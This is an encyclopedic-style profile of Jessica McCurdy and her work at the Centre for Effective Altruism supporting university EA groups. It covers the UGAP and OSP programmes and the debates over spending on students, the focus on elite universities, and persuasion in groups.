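# Jessica McCurdy on University Groups and AI Safety Field-Building

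## Who Jessica McCurdy is and why she works on university groups

Jessica McCurdy is an organiser in the effective altruism movement. She worked on the movement's local groups from her student years at Yale until 2026, first running one and then, at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), supporting the people who run them. CEA is a charity that supports groups, conferences and the EA Forum, the website where the community holds much of its debate. She has expressed her views mostly in talks, rough notes and comments on other people's posts.

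Effective altruism (EA) is a project and a community that uses evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and to do it. Its members work on global poverty, farmed animals, pandemics and the risks of advanced AI, among other problems. They also debate which problems most deserve effort, which they call cause prioritisation. Some choose their careers based on the answer, while others give money, often through the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of one's income to charity.

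### What a student group does

A university EA group is a student club open to many causes. Members of Yale's group volunteer once a month at a sanctuary for farmed animals and spend a week promoting the pledge with speakers, tables and one-to-one meetings, according to *Yale Effective Altruism*, a listing by Dwight Hall, the university's centre for student service.

Most newcomers enter through an introductory fellowship, which is a discussion course. Columbia EA (2025) advertised its version as an eight-week programme on ideas such as cost-effectiveness. The Yale Herald's *The Future Fund Runs Out* (2024) gives an outsider's view of a fellowship at Yale in autumn 2022. The group met for an hour each week to discuss subjects ranging from animal rights to utilitarianism to the existential risk of AI. At the last meeting, an undergraduate and four fellows discussed criticisms of EA.

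Groups also hold retreats, where members spend a few days together away from their usual routine. McCurdy says one retreat she ran may have led to two hires that would not otherwise have happened at Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

All this is community building, which means introducing people to a set of ideas, connecting them with each other and helping them act on the ideas. AI safety field-building has a narrower aim, to increase the number and skill of people working to reduce risks from AI. A student who joins an AI safety group has already chosen that problem and spends the term on readings, technical training or research. A student in an EA group starts by asking which problem to work on, and may end up working on AI safety, global health or neither. Much of the argument about McCurdy's work is about whether that earlier step is worth the time.

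### From Yale to CEA

McCurdy finished high school in 2017, she says in a Forum comment collected in *All of Jessica McCurdy's Comments + Replies*. In *Rekindling the Fire* (2024), a talk at a Boston conference, she says she has worked in EA groups since that same year. She studied cognitive science at Yale and led Yale EA. CEA's staff page *Jessica McCurdy* adds that she helped start groups elsewhere and made trainings and workshops for organisers.

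In her work at Yale, McCurdy was willing to drop her own advice. Yale had been unusual in recommending that groups admit only some applicants to the introductory fellowship. Its organisers scored each applicant on several traits instead of giving a single overall mark, partly to reduce unconscious bias. Then they noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in had become extremely engaged. McCurdy and Thomas Woodside compared application scores with later engagement, found no correlation, and tentatively advised other groups to stop being selective if they had room. The comparison provided little evidence about the people Yale had turned away, and a narrow spread of scores among those admitted makes any correlation harder to find, so it is better evidence against fine ranking than against all selection.

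Over one winter she also wrote a training for about 100 discussion leaders of EA Virtual Programs, the online version of these courses. She kept the material general and published it as the *Group Discussion Facilitator Training Guide* so other organisers could run it. An organiser in the Philippines replied that they planned to do so.

Her thesis work with the psychologist Matti Wilks became *Who gives?* (2023), a paper by Wilks, McCurdy and Paul Bloom. It found that people who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge are more open-minded than others and have wider moral concern. PsyPost's *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* points out that the study did not measure income or social status, which may explain part of the difference.

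She began at CEA with trainings for student organisers. By June 2022, Dalton (2022) had named her in *CEA's Managing Director is leaving CEA* as one of three people who would carry on the departing director's work on groups. By then, she and her colleague Jesse Rothman had helped start more than 30 student groups through the University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), CEA's programme for new groups. In October 2023 she announced in *Why you should (maybe) apply to the CEA University Groups Team!* that she was moving from leading the university team to being Head of Groups. That role also covered city and national groups and the virtual programmes, and her team supported over 300 groups.

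Her last job at CEA took her further from campuses. She became Director of Community Growth during 2025 and led the work on growing the EA community, one of the aims of *Stewardship*, CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026. McCurdy's *Growing Requires Growth* (2026) reports a 25% rise in engagement with CEA's programmes. It also acknowledges that she had moved much of the groups team's capacity onto growth, "and the Groups team suffered", a trade-off she still endorses.

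In the same post, she announced that she had decided to leave CEA, where she had spent her entire full-time career. She did not name a next job. CEA advertised for a successor, a *Director of Community Growth*, to take on the events team as well as her old portfolio. In late November 2026, neither McCurdy nor anyone with that title appeared on CEA's *Meet the team* page.

McCurdy's career has not included AI safety research. She writes as someone who works with group organisers, so her opinions about AI safety groups carry much more weight when they rest on what she has seen students do than when they depend on how dangerous AI is or which research might help. The capacity in which she speaks also matters. She marks some of her Forum comments as purely personal, and in others she answers as head of a team but declines to speak for CEA as a whole.

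### The case for working with students

McCurdy (2022) made her case for university groups in *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a talk at EAGxBoston, a regional effective altruism conference. She said that people generally need decades to build the expertise and influence that let them do a great deal of good, and her slides put the usual peak in people's fifties and sixties. She argued that campus organising may be an exception, because student organisers already live among the people they want to reach and know their culture, which makes undergraduates the experts at this task. The Centre for Effective Altruism took a similar view when it recruited for its Campus Specialist programme, which paid people to build up a group over two years or more. It suggested that the job might be among the best options of a person's twenties.

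That explains why a student should do the organising. Why students should be the audience is a separate matter, and here the slides give three reasons under the heading "Critical Window". Students are not yet locked in to a career. They are forming their peer groups. And they are thinking about their priorities anyway. In 2023 she put the underlying belief more generally: people's paths depend heavily on circumstance, on whom they spend time with and who happens to recommend an opportunity. If so, a modest push at 19 can move a whole working life, where the same push at 45 would meet a mortgage and a pension. (The same openness makes a student easy to persuade badly, which is where her critics come in.)

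She also saw a gap to fill, writing in her slides that college career offices often fail to help students who want to do good, while the consultancy McKinsey spends about $1 million per campus per year. Her vision for 2024 was that most students at the top 200 universities would hear about EA, have a real conversation about it and get a route to opportunities. The slides show 15 schools in spring 2021, 65 in fall 2022 and, with a question mark, 200 in 2024. By October 2023, CEA counted more than 150 university groups, which is fairly close to 200. Awareness does not seem to have come as close to her goal, since McCurdy was still writing while leading CEA's growth work that very few people had heard of EA.

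In *Rekindling the Fire*, McCurdy argues that a weekly discussion can change someone's career because many people already agree with an idea but do nothing about it. Groups bring the same people together repeatedly, and the relationships they form motivate them to act. McCurdy herself had privately concluded that taking the Giving What We Can pledge was right, but she signed only after watching people she respected in her group do so and talk about it. She insists that groups should help people act on values they have reflected on, and that pressure or aggressive recruiting would go against the spirit of EA.

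McCurdy's main argument for working on university groups is what she calls the multiplier effect: a graduate who helps several others into high-impact jobs can do several times as much good as she would by taking one such job herself. The 2022 slides list people meant to illustrate this, including someone who helped bring plant-based meat to American fast-food chains and someone who influenced $16 billion of pandemic funding. How much credit an organiser can claim for such people depends on her counterfactual impact, the difference she made compared with what would have happened without her. If she helps four students into good careers and each had an even chance of getting there anyway, she can claim credit for two careers at most, and less if a book, a friend and a conference also helped. McCurdy concedes that this is hard to calculate but maintains that the principle still holds.

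She has since offered her own group as an example. In a post on *Jessica McCurdy's Shortform*, written almost a decade after she started, she reports that a former co-organiser sent her a list of 15 past members now working on global catastrophic risks. She thinks some of them may be among the ten people with the most effect on American AI policy related to those risks. She calls EA groups "overpowered", though she grants that her group's results are not the median. A reader asked whether anyone had followed up with the people who came once or twice and never returned. Ambitious students at Yale tend to reach influential jobs with or without a club, so the list shows that a group can quickly have such alumni, but not how many of the 15 would have reached such jobs without it.

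McCurdy says running a group also benefits the organiser. She has joked that she learned more practical skills from running hers than from her classes, citing people management, project management and recruitment. In a 2024 talk, she said that while at CEA she had sent hiring managers over 50 lists of organisers who might suit their vacancies. She gave the talk as CEA's Head of Groups, and CEA published the transcript while it was hiring, which matters when weighing her claims.

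Both talks encourage people to become organisers (the full text of one slide is "You (yes you!)"), but they also include reasons not to. Someone still learning EA ideas should probably wait, because newcomers will assume the organiser's version is accurate. Other reasons are having a better offer that can't be put off, being good at research but not with people, or being on a campus that already has plenty of organisers. Organisers also get slow feedback, since about two years often pass between something they do and a student's first high-impact job.

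### Running a group, or supporting those who do

In 2023 McCurdy described two levels of this work. Running a group is "meta EA": the organiser introduces people to the ideas, talks with them one to one, and does good only through what they go on to do. Supporting organisers is "meta-meta EA", which includes starting groups at universities that have none, advising the students who run them, and passing on what other groups have learned. This support is attractive because one good piece of advice can improve dozens of groups. It is also needed because student organisers graduate and groups lapse. She closed the 2022 talk with an anecdote about Stanford, and her slides used the word "dark" for the years 2016 to 2020 there.

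McCurdy chose the second level, and explained her preference when a reader of CEA's October 2023 job advertisement asked how to decide between the two. She thinks work on CEA's groups team can have a more scalable impact, but most of her other reasons concern fit. She wanted experienced managers and an organisation that already had systems for budgets and hiring. She liked having colleagues who were all committed, whereas a student group depends on volunteers with other things to do. She did not want to be tied to one city. She also finds it much harder to introduce people to EA than to work with organisers who are already excited about it.

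She also gives reasons against working at CEA. An organiser on campus can watch someone go from never having heard of EA to a high-impact career, while CEA's staff work through people who work through others, so their contribution is hard to see. Her job was mostly remote, and campus organisers get more time with people in person and form deeper friendships. A larger organisation also has legal checks and budget approvals, and has commitments to so many people that it can't change direction quickly.

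It also matters how replaceable someone is in each role. If CEA turns away one good applicant, it hires the next, who may be nearly as good, so little may be lost. If a university's only willing organiser leaves for CEA, that university may have no group at all. Staying could then be the better choice, even if the CEA job does more good in total. McCurdy thinks the decision should depend on personal fit and comparative advantage, and reminds applicants that without organisers on the ground the groups team "would have very little to no impact".

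## How CEA supported new groups, and the dispute over money and elite universities

In 2022 CEA had about one and a half full-time staff for around 100 university groups, and McCurdy admitted that they could not keep up with what each group was doing. Her team used UGAP to address this. New groups mostly need the same things, such as a semester plan, a way to find members and a first introductory fellowship, so CEA could prepare these once and have experienced organisers pass them on. In *[Applications Open] CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP)*, McCurdy and CEA Groups Team (2022) advertised the programme as a way to get from a couple of interested organisers to a mid-sized group. They offered start dates in July and August to suit academic years in both hemispheres.

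### What an organiser got from UGAP

McCurdy said people should spend at least 25 hours engaging with EA ideas before helping to start a group. She often thought they should spend more, though some excellent organisers had come straight out of an introductory fellowship. Because hours are a poor measure of understanding, her staff also interviewed applicants and put counterarguments to them. She said CEA most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the main arguments about them. CEA told these applicants to read, then apply again. It did admit some people who were aware of the gaps in their knowledge.

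Successful applicants attended an online kickoff session on group strategy. Each then met a mentor, usually weekly for the first one to three months and every two weeks after that. CEA also supplied a sample semester plan, coaching on posters and stalls, training for discussion leaders and money for expenses. The main organisers could receive a stipend, and CEA held part of it back until the end of the semester to check that they had done what it asked. (It later made stipends opt-in, amid an argument over whether to pay organisers at all.)

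All of this support went to the people running groups, and their members got much less. McCurdy has since explained that her team had seen evidence that much of the impact came from the organisers themselves. On that view, a group that failed could still have been worth supporting if its organiser went on to an important job.

### From seven groups to a plateau

UGAP began in autumn 2021 with groups at Berkeley, Georgetown, Cornell, Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, Williams and BYU Idaho. CEA reported that these groups helped 105 students finish a fellowship, and that organisers gave the pilot 9.1 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. Staff concluded that they should hold fewer meetings, simplify funding and find more mentors. In spring 2022 they took on 30 groups, including ones in Delhi and Hong Kong, and had 12 mentors to support them.

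About 50 more groups then registered their interest. McCurdy's team worried about running out of mentors, so it tried a two-week Starter Program before the autumn 2022 semester. The programme gave 81 groups basic resources and one mentor meeting each while staff decided who should continue. CEA acknowledged several problems. Mentors had to help organisers and assess them in the same call, and some organisers felt they were in a job interview. Staff missed deadlines, and printed materials arrived late. The programme also encouraged a few groups whose leaders still needed to learn more about EA. CEA turned out to have enough mentors.

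McCurdy, who wrote that review, still did not think her team had grown too fast. She reasoned that mistakes are easier to notice than the good a smaller programme would have failed to do. That may be true, but the same argument could justify almost any expansion, so the results of the full programme matter more.

Joris, McCurdy and colleagues published those results in *Retrospective* (2023). In the autumn 2022 round, 63 groups in 21 countries completed UGAP, with about 112 organisers, 104 of whom took stipends. Running the round took about 0.9 of a full-time post at CEA, including work on a retreat for 38 of the organisers but not the mentors' time. Organisers rated their likelihood of recommending UGAP at 9.04 out of 10 and their mentors at 8.7. Almost 700 people finished an introductory fellowship at these groups in 2022, and 250 went to an EA conference.

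These figures show that organisers were busy and liked the programme, but it is harder to tell what UGAP changed. The team asked organisers to count their "highly engaged EAs", a loose label for people who take significant actions because of the ideas. Only 27 groups answered, reporting 55 to 66 people who had become highly engaged that semester. Joris and colleagues suspected that organisers overcount, and offered a "very, very rough guess" that 15 to 25 people would not have become highly engaged without their group. That is an estimate of the groups' effect rather than UGAP's, since some of the groups would have existed without the programme.

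The most useful answers came from 20 organisers who described what their semester would have been like without UGAP. Ten expected it to have been the same or very similar. Six said they would not have run a fellowship, and three said they would not have been organisers at all. Almost everyone said they would have felt less confident or less supported. The sample is small (20 of 112), and perhaps a fifth of the whole cohort had more experience than UGAP was designed for, which would make "the same" a more common answer. Still, UGAP probably made a large difference to a minority of groups and gave many of the others mainly encouragement.

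The more experienced organisers had also complained that parts of UGAP did not help them, and CEA restricted it to new groups. McCurdy's team thought it had a decent idea of how to start a group but was much less sure what an established one should look like. The spring 2023 cohort was much smaller, with 27 groups and 42 organisers. When a Forum user asked about the trend, McCurdy replied that the number of new groups had roughly levelled off at 20 to 40 a semester, and that she did not expect the programme to keep growing.

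That winter, CEA piloted a separate scheme for existing groups, the Organizer Support Program (OSP). More than 60 organisers joined the first full version, and McCurdy was already considering merging it with the programme for new groups. CEA merged them in May 2024, when it told students without a group, in *Launch and grow your university group*, to apply directly to OSP.

UGAP therefore no longer runs under its own name, but OSP does. In 2026 OSP was open to university, city and national groups. *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* promised at least three meetings with a mentor and reported a total of over 600 organisers in 43 countries. Applicants for the autumn round had until 14 June to complete *Apply for OSP Fall '26!* and record answers to four short questions. In *Apply to mentor EA groups*, CEA said it expected 70% of that round's mentees to keep their mentor for the whole semester.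 The CEA Groups Team also brought back its grants for group expenses after pausing them for a summer. When it had fewer than three full-time staff, it had dropped its winter retreat for organisers and its summer internship, but did not rule out running either again.

### CEA gives up its campus specialists

UGAP was the cheap part of CEA's university work. The Campus Specialist programme was much more ambitious and concentrated its paid organisers at a few "focus" universities. CEA ended it in spring 2022. The head of CEA's groups team at the time, not McCurdy, announced the decision.

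The main reason was that CEA had tried to serve new student groups, leading student groups and city groups at once, and was serving the leading student groups least well. In a survey that January, full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford rated CEA's support at 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 5.1 for support from elsewhere. Organisers of younger groups at focus universities gave averages of 4.8 and 5.4. The comparison is a little unfair to CEA, which split its services into more items and had designed some of them for less experienced people. But the staff had other reasons for doubt. Weekly video calls for management had helped less than they hoped, requests for basic support had more than tripled, and they suspected that CEA's presence was discouraging others from trying things.

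Open Philanthropy took over much of the funding with two new fellowships. One paid organisers at any university, and the other offered promising early-career people more than $100,000 a year for two years. CEA insisted that it still valued the work and was only changing who paid for it. McCurdy later said there was no plan to restart the specialist programme, though her team was looking into retreats for organisers at top universities, which had been better received than other parts of the programme.

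### Should CEA spend like McKinsey?

Jack Lewars missed that announcement. About a week later, in *FTX/CEA* (2022), he called on CEA and FTX to publish the rough calculations behind their spending on grants and community building. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was funding EA projects on a large scale. Lewars had found a mixture of "anxiety and scorn" about money at a recent EA conference. One student said CEA had sent their group $5,000 to spend on dinners after being told the group needed nothing.

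McCurdy answered the same afternoon on behalf of CEA's groups team. She said that CEA had not sent money to any group that hadn't asked for it, although someone might have encouraged a group to ask for more. Her team handled too many small grants to publish a calculation for each, so she explained its general reasoning. She repeated the figure of $1 million a year per campus from her Boston talk, this time applying it to spending by Facebook and Goldman Sachs as well as McKinsey, and wrote that such firms draw students into careers that "probably at best have a neutral impact on the world". She thought that spending at least as much as McKinsey made sense in expected value terms, given the money available to EA, its projected growth and the value of a whole career, and that even a small chance of changing someone's career could justify paying for a dinner.

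McCurdy said CEA planned to spend about $1.5 million in 2022 on support for university groups across about 75 campuses, or about $20,000 per campus, a fiftieth of her figure for the firms. Lewars had been thinking of a much larger sum, perhaps $50 million a year, based on an earlier CEA plan for campus centres at 17 universities costing up to $3 million each. Max Dalton of CEA replied that the whole groups budget was $5.4 million and that most of the campus centre work was passing to Open Philanthropy. Lewars said he would have left CEA out of his post if he had known. By then, though, the discussion had moved on to whether McCurdy's reasoning was sound.

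The $1 million figure had no source. A reader who was considering recruiting computer science students for AI safety jobs asked where it came from, and two others tried to answer. One had found only a 2018 American survey, which put the average cost of hiring a graduate at $6,110. The other reasoned that a firm with several well-paid recruiters assigned to one leading university must be spending at least $1 million there. That is plausible for a few famous campuses but is weak evidence about spending at others.

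A commenter called Larks disputed the claim about the firms' impact, arguing that Facebook keeps friends in touch, McKinsey spreads good management practice and Goldman Sachs helps companies raise money. Larks wanted CEA to weigh these benefits before dismissing all three firms. Others thought Larks was too generous, especially to Facebook. The next day McCurdy withdrew the claim. She said she had meant only that EA careers do much more good on average, and that this was her personal view and not necessarily CEA's. She did not withdraw the $1 million figure or the case for spending on students, neither of which depends on the claim about the firms.

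Lucas Lewit-Mendes raised what is probably the most serious problem with the comparison. A donor choosing between student dinners and the programmes recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, needs to know which does more good per dollar, and McKinsey's spending is irrelevant to that. Nathan Barnard suggested that the firms' budgets are still evidence that campus recruitment works, and that EA has to compete with them for the same students. He has a point, but consultancies offer well-paid jobs, so their success is weak evidence that free dinners and discussions of malaria nets will work.

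The thread's full title was *FTX/CEA—show us your numbers!*, and several readers gave their own estimates. One supposed that offering a $15 dinner makes someone 10% more likely to come, and that coming makes them 1% more likely to have a very impactful career, which the reader valued at $10,000 a year in donations for 40 years. On these assumptions, each dinner has a one in a thousand chance of producing a career worth $400,000, so it returns $400 on average. Lewars thought the percentages were far too high, perhaps by orders of magnitude. If the true chance is a hundredth of that estimate, the average return is $4, less than the dinner's cost.

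Another reader pointed out that even a correct estimate of a recruit's worth sets only an upper limit on what to pay. If a good recruit is worth $1 million but costs $100,000 to find, someone who pays the full million gives up nine other recruits. The reply was that the cheap opportunities run out, so a movement with plenty of money should then fund more expensive ones as long as they beat its other options. Both points are right, so McCurdy's team needed an estimate of what the next career change would cost, which they could not get from a rival's recruitment budget.

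One commenter also doubted that keeping students away from McKinsey helps. They would much rather hire somebody with two years at the firm than a new graduate, since no EA organisation could match its training. Barnard answered that students are unusually easy to recruit, unlike people who have already joined a consultancy. David Nash wasn't convinced, because EA had put so much more effort into reaching students than professionals.

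McCurdy's critics asked for less information than she had declined to provide. Guy Raveh suggested that CEA publish its general reasoning, a regularly updated list of grants and totals for each kind of activity. Another commenter complained that after about 13 years of community building there was still little strong evidence of what it achieved, and proposed choosing at random which of 30 to 40 universities would get professional organisers a year before the others. Such a trial would have delayed some useful work, but it would have provided evidence that no survey of organisers can. Some readers worried more that CEA was too cautious. One argued that moving slowly also does harm, which nobody notices because it makes no headlines. A commenter called calebp would personally have been excited to see CEA spend much more if it could reduce the risks to its reputation and the community's health,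 and the small chance of something going badly wrong.

McCurdy's argument also relied on the projected growth of EA's funds. One calculation in the thread used a hypothetical in which Bankman-Fried gave away $20 billion. FTX collapsed that November, which made the case for spending much weaker, because it depended on the movement having more money than it could easily use.

### The case for favouring top universities

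CEA's attention was scarcer than its money, and McCurdy thought a good deal of that attention should go to a few elite universities. She explained why in a reply to someone posting as kta, who was leaving the EA community and had been hurt by this policy, among other things. McCurdy said the idea had made her uncomfortable too when she first came across it, because she knew many brilliant people who had not gone to elite universities and knew of many disadvantages that keep people out of them.

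McCurdy still endorsed giving top universities priority, though not exclusive priority. A small team has to choose which groups to support when it is testing a new kind of support or can work closely with only a few groups. Top universities have the highest concentrations of people who will become very influential, partly because of whom they admit and partly because of the unfair advantages they confer. McCurdy wanted to use this to get more people into high-impact careers. She also believed that most people with extremely impactful careers would come from elsewhere, and gave this as part of the reason for setting up UGAP.

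Those two beliefs are compatible, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that 20 top universities produce 300 of the next 1,000 highly influential people, and 2,000 other universities produce the remaining 700. Most of the 1,000 then come from outside the top 20, but each top university produces 15 on average, while the others produce about one for every three campuses. An adviser with time for only one campus should therefore pick a top one, and an online programme that costs little per group should take applicants from everywhere. CEA divided its work roughly this way. The calculation leaves out counterfactual impact, which may be smaller at famous universities for the same reason that McCurdy's list of Yale alumni is hard to interpret.

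In the replies collected with McCurdy's comments, kta accepted the reasoning but said it had felt as though CEA "had favorite kids", and reported many private messages from people who felt the same. Guy Raveh objected on principle, arguing that even if the claim about influence is true, building a strategy on it means surrendering to an unequal system that EA could be trying to change. He argued that it also reduces community building to a funnel into positions the system has already defined. McCurdy's argument has no real answer to this, because it takes the distribution of influence as given and addresses what a small team can do next year.

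A commenter called Arepo accepted the need to prioritise but thought overall university rank was a crude way to do it. Departments are also ranked, and Arepo knew someone who had chosen a university for its better department in their subject, then found that EA organisations marked them down for the university's lower overall rank. Arepo expected that combining the departmental rankings would take a fairly large but low-skilled one-off effort, then a little upkeep. Another reader suggested dropping the elite focus for people in mid-career, because their track record is a better guide than where they studied.

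CEA could have accepted these objections to the filter and still been selective. It remained interested in a small number of campuses. In its review of summer 2023, CEA was considering support for more "top" universities, and by October 2024 it was testing closer support for a few selected groups and hiring someone to lead the work.

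## What she thinks makes a group good, and the criticism of persuasion and poor reasoning

Choosing the right campuses achieves little if the groups there put good people off. In July 2022 McCurdy published her advice on running a group, adapted from the session that opened each round of UGAP. Three colleagues reviewed the post, which gives the views of the groups team, not of CEA as a whole. Much of the wording came from the Global Challenges Project, another organisation that supports student organisers. The advice is mostly about stopping a new group from going badly. Organisers also read an account of running Stanford's group to learn how to make their own excellent.

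### The advice and its reasons

McCurdy wants organisers to admit what they don't know. She describes the organiser as "a fellow explorer", not a teacher. Leading a group tempts people to sound more certain than they are, and clever newcomers notice bluffing. The most promising newcomers are also likely to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. An organiser who admits that a question is unanswered earns their trust and keeps the question open.

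But an organiser who seems to know nothing gives people little reason to come back, so McCurdy also wants organisers to spend a significant amount of their time learning. One reader thought organisers were already too humble. Newcomers who ask about a popular cause often want to know EA's view of it, and the reader thought a clear answer was more honest than a vague remark about respecting many values. McCurdy would probably accept that if the organiser had done the reading.

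She advises groups to make one big recruitment push at the start of the semester, as any club would, and then concentrate on the members who seem most willing to act on the ideas. She thinks someone who chooses a career through careful cause prioritisation may do orders of magnitude more good than someone who redirects part of their existing donations. Attendance is a bad target because free snacks will raise it. She suggests holding many one-to-one meetings with committed members, and sessions where they apply together for advice from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

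McCurdy also wants members to become friends, because friends find it easier to talk about their deepest values or choose a career together. She therefore considers board games or an afternoon at the beach a good use of a group's time. But she thinks a sizeable share of members should end up working on the world's problems, not only on running a pleasant club.

She tells organisers not to try to sell people on EA. People who have just discovered EA often can't believe how ineffective everyone else is, and they become less careful about the truth when they try to convert others. If someone stops coming and has ignored a few messages, the organiser should probably let them go. A group also shouldn't water down impartiality or cause-neutrality (the willingness to work on whichever problem turns out to matter most) to keep people who reject those ideas. But organisers should watch who leaves,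 because if women, ethnic minorities or poorer students drop out more than others, something besides the ideas may be driving them away. This matters most in new groups, whose members tend to resemble the founders.

McCurdy also described three common pitfalls for groups in a talk at an EA Global conference in the Bay Area. A group can be too zealous, so that sceptics leave and the people who remain are uncritical. It can be too open, treating causes as if they were all equally promising, which wastes organisers' time and misrepresents EA. Or it can be too exclusionary, dismissing people's ideas until it becomes insular and reasons badly. These faults are hard for organisers to see from inside, so she advised them to ask outsiders and to map out how their activities are supposed to do good. Avoiding one fault can lead to another, since an organiser who talks more about a few favoured causes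 for fear of being too open may become too zealous.

### Giving time according to impact

The 2022 post advises organisers to "distribute your time proportionately to impact", which is hard to do without steering people. Organisers can't observe a 19-year-old's future impact, so they have to guess it, partly from which problem the student seems likely to work on. Suppose an organiser has 11 hours for one-to-one meetings and believes that a career in AI safety does ten times as much good as one in climate policy. An organiser who took the advice literally would spend ten hours with a student who leans towards AI and one hour with a student who leans towards climate. The organiser hasn't argued with either student, but both can see that leaning towards AI gets more attention.

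McCurdy's post contains a partial defence. She asks organisers to favour people who want to reason deeply about EA principles and act on them, which depends on how someone thinks rather than which cause they pick. A student who argues carefully for climate work would then get as much time as one who argues carefully for AI safety. But her reason for favouring anyone is their expected impact, and her warning about being too open requires organisers to have a view on which causes are best. An organiser who has read about EA for six months will struggle to judge a student's reasoning separately from their choice of cause, especially since people who agree with us usually seem to be reasoning well.

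Her study of Yale's fellowship applications, written with Woodside, shows how hard it is to predict even who will stay involved. They compared interview scores with engagement in four cohorts from spring 2019 to summer 2020, ranking at most 17 people in each. Engagement ranged from becoming the group's president to dropping out of the fellowship and never returning. The rank correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, where 1 would mean the scores put everyone in the right order and 0 would mean there was no relationship.

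The study had so few people that it could easily have missed a real relationship. For autumn 2019, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.69. Some readers worried about the narrow range of scores, and the Yale organisers replied that in some academic terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. They couldn't usefully follow the rejected applicants, because they knew of only about three who later got involved, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. The group at the London School of Economics later ran a similar analysis. Its total scores didn't predict engagement either, but some of the component scores did, so the group blamed the way it had added them up.

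These results modestly support McCurdy's advice to recruit broadly and then see who becomes engaged. They don't support guesses about impact, because the Yale scale measured involvement in the club. A former fellow who took an important job but had no further contact with the group would have ranked low.

### The people whom recruiters miss

In 2022 a student argued that groups were driving away some of the people EA needed most. The student had known about EA for years before university but found the local group off-putting, partly because it seemed to try too hard with its offers of walks and career advice. A friend elsewhere had raised objections in the first session of an introductory fellowship. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and then built on the claims he had disputed. The student also disliked scripted introductions and organisers recording private conversations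 in databases without asking.

The student thought these habits had a common cause. People at the centre of EA want a larger community that also reasons well, but a new organiser hears only that success means more highly engaged members, because those are easy to count. The student imagined two newcomers. Alice has met plenty of persuasive people with strange ideas and wants her objections answered before she commits. Bob feels aimless, and accepting the arguments would give him a purpose and friends. An organiser with a target to meet will spend a free hour on Bob. He may then become an organiser and recruit more people like himself, so the count rises while the group gets worse at criticising its own ideas. The organiser doesn't find out, because people who leave rarely explain why.

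This would matter less if EA mainly needed people like Bob. But when EA leaders were surveyed about what the community lacked, they ranked government expertise, management and the ability to set priorities above technical AI skills. The student suspected that people with those talents took longer to persuade. The student accepted that focusing on highly engaged people makes sense in AI safety, where one person doing the work may be worth more than a hundred who merely approve of it. It is less clear that one committed EA in government is worth more than a hundred civil servants who have thought seriously about the ideas and would take a phone call.

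This is a plausible account of how groups could go wrong, but the evidence for it was a few stories about the student and friends, one of whom had apparently never been to an EA event. A longtime organiser in Cambridge added that, at a freshers' fair, people at a nearby stall had overheard roughly ten groups of three call EA a cult, or 1% to 2% of those who passed. Another reader didn't want to change much in response to what a few 18-year-olds thought after a few minutes. The student proposed offering pizza to people who dropped out of the fellowship in exchange for their honest opinion, which would produce better evidence.

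McCurdy's 2022 advice had already warned against salesmanship and attendance targets. The student went further and told organisers to stop thinking in terms of producing highly engaged people. But McCurdy's team continued to ask groups how many such people they had produced.

### What Dave Banerjee saw at Columbia

Dave Banerjee led Columbia's EA group for a year, then resigned and left the community. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he writes that about three months after he got involved, he was flown to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat. Almost everyone at the retreat told him AI safety was the most important cause. He went home convinced of this and of longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Months later, after rereading some of EA's critics, he decided he had been "duped". He had also noticed that people rewarded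 him for saying he cared about AI safety and asked for reasons only when he said he didn't.

In the last week of a fellowship he was leading, Banerjee asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. Two picked AI safety, two picked global health and one picked climate change. The two who picked AI safety had no background in it, and he later came to think their reasoning had probably gone wrong somewhere. At the time, however, he pushed them towards conferences, workshops and more advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three. His account shows how an organiser who allocates time according to impact can end up steering people.

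Banerjee also thinks the course affects who stays in the group. It begins with cost-effectiveness, global health and animals, then turns to existential risk, longtermism and AI. People who like the later weeks stay, while those who preferred the earlier ones may decide that EA has no place for them. Over time, the group fills up with people who share the views of those who wrote the syllabus. He admits to exaggerating, and suspects that he overestimates how much discussion leaders influence people.

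He also argues that retreats leave participants more certain than they should be. They are in an unfamiliar place, where disagreeing with the organisers makes them conspicuous. For several days they hear confident claims about subjects they know little about, with no time to read the counterarguments. If they check the claims later, they have to overcome the certainty they went home with.

Several readers criticized the fellowship example. They argued that two people out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, that nobody expects a student to study climate science before deciding that climate change is the top priority, and that the usual introductions to AI safety need little technical knowledge. One reader proposed a better test, which was whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard. The objections succeed against Banerjee's demand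 for a background in AI, but not against his account of his own conduct, since he rewarded the answer without testing the reasoning.

It is also unclear how common his experience was. An organiser at the University of Waterloo, whose group runs projects rather than an introductory fellowship, had seen none of these problems and suggested that Banerjee's title should have referred only to Columbia. Another former organiser, at a different university, reported an experience almost identical to Banerjee's. Others remembered senior people in EA pressing them hard to justify their concern about AI.

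### McCurdy's reply

McCurdy answered Banerjee as leader of CEA's university groups team, again without speaking for CEA as a whole. She said her team was also "quite worried" about how student groups reasoned, and that its published advice should perhaps have started with more concrete examples. Her main evidence that the team had acted was its interviews, in which UGAP staff put counterarguments to applicants, though she conceded that some people passed who shouldn't have. She thought most clubs asked less of their leaders. She had been drawn to her own group at Yale because it was sceptical about everything, and she was sad that some other groups had lost that scepticism.

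The interviews test organisers, but Banerjee's example was about participants. An organiser can know all the counterarguments and still give more attention to members who reach the favoured conclusion. McCurdy does not discuss that incentive in her reply, or how a course can gradually lose everyone who preferred its first three weeks.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found EA, had described the incentive in an earlier comment and said that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs. He pointed out that a group can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. McCurdy found many of his points compelling, but did not explain how CEA might measure a group's success in developing such independent thinkers.

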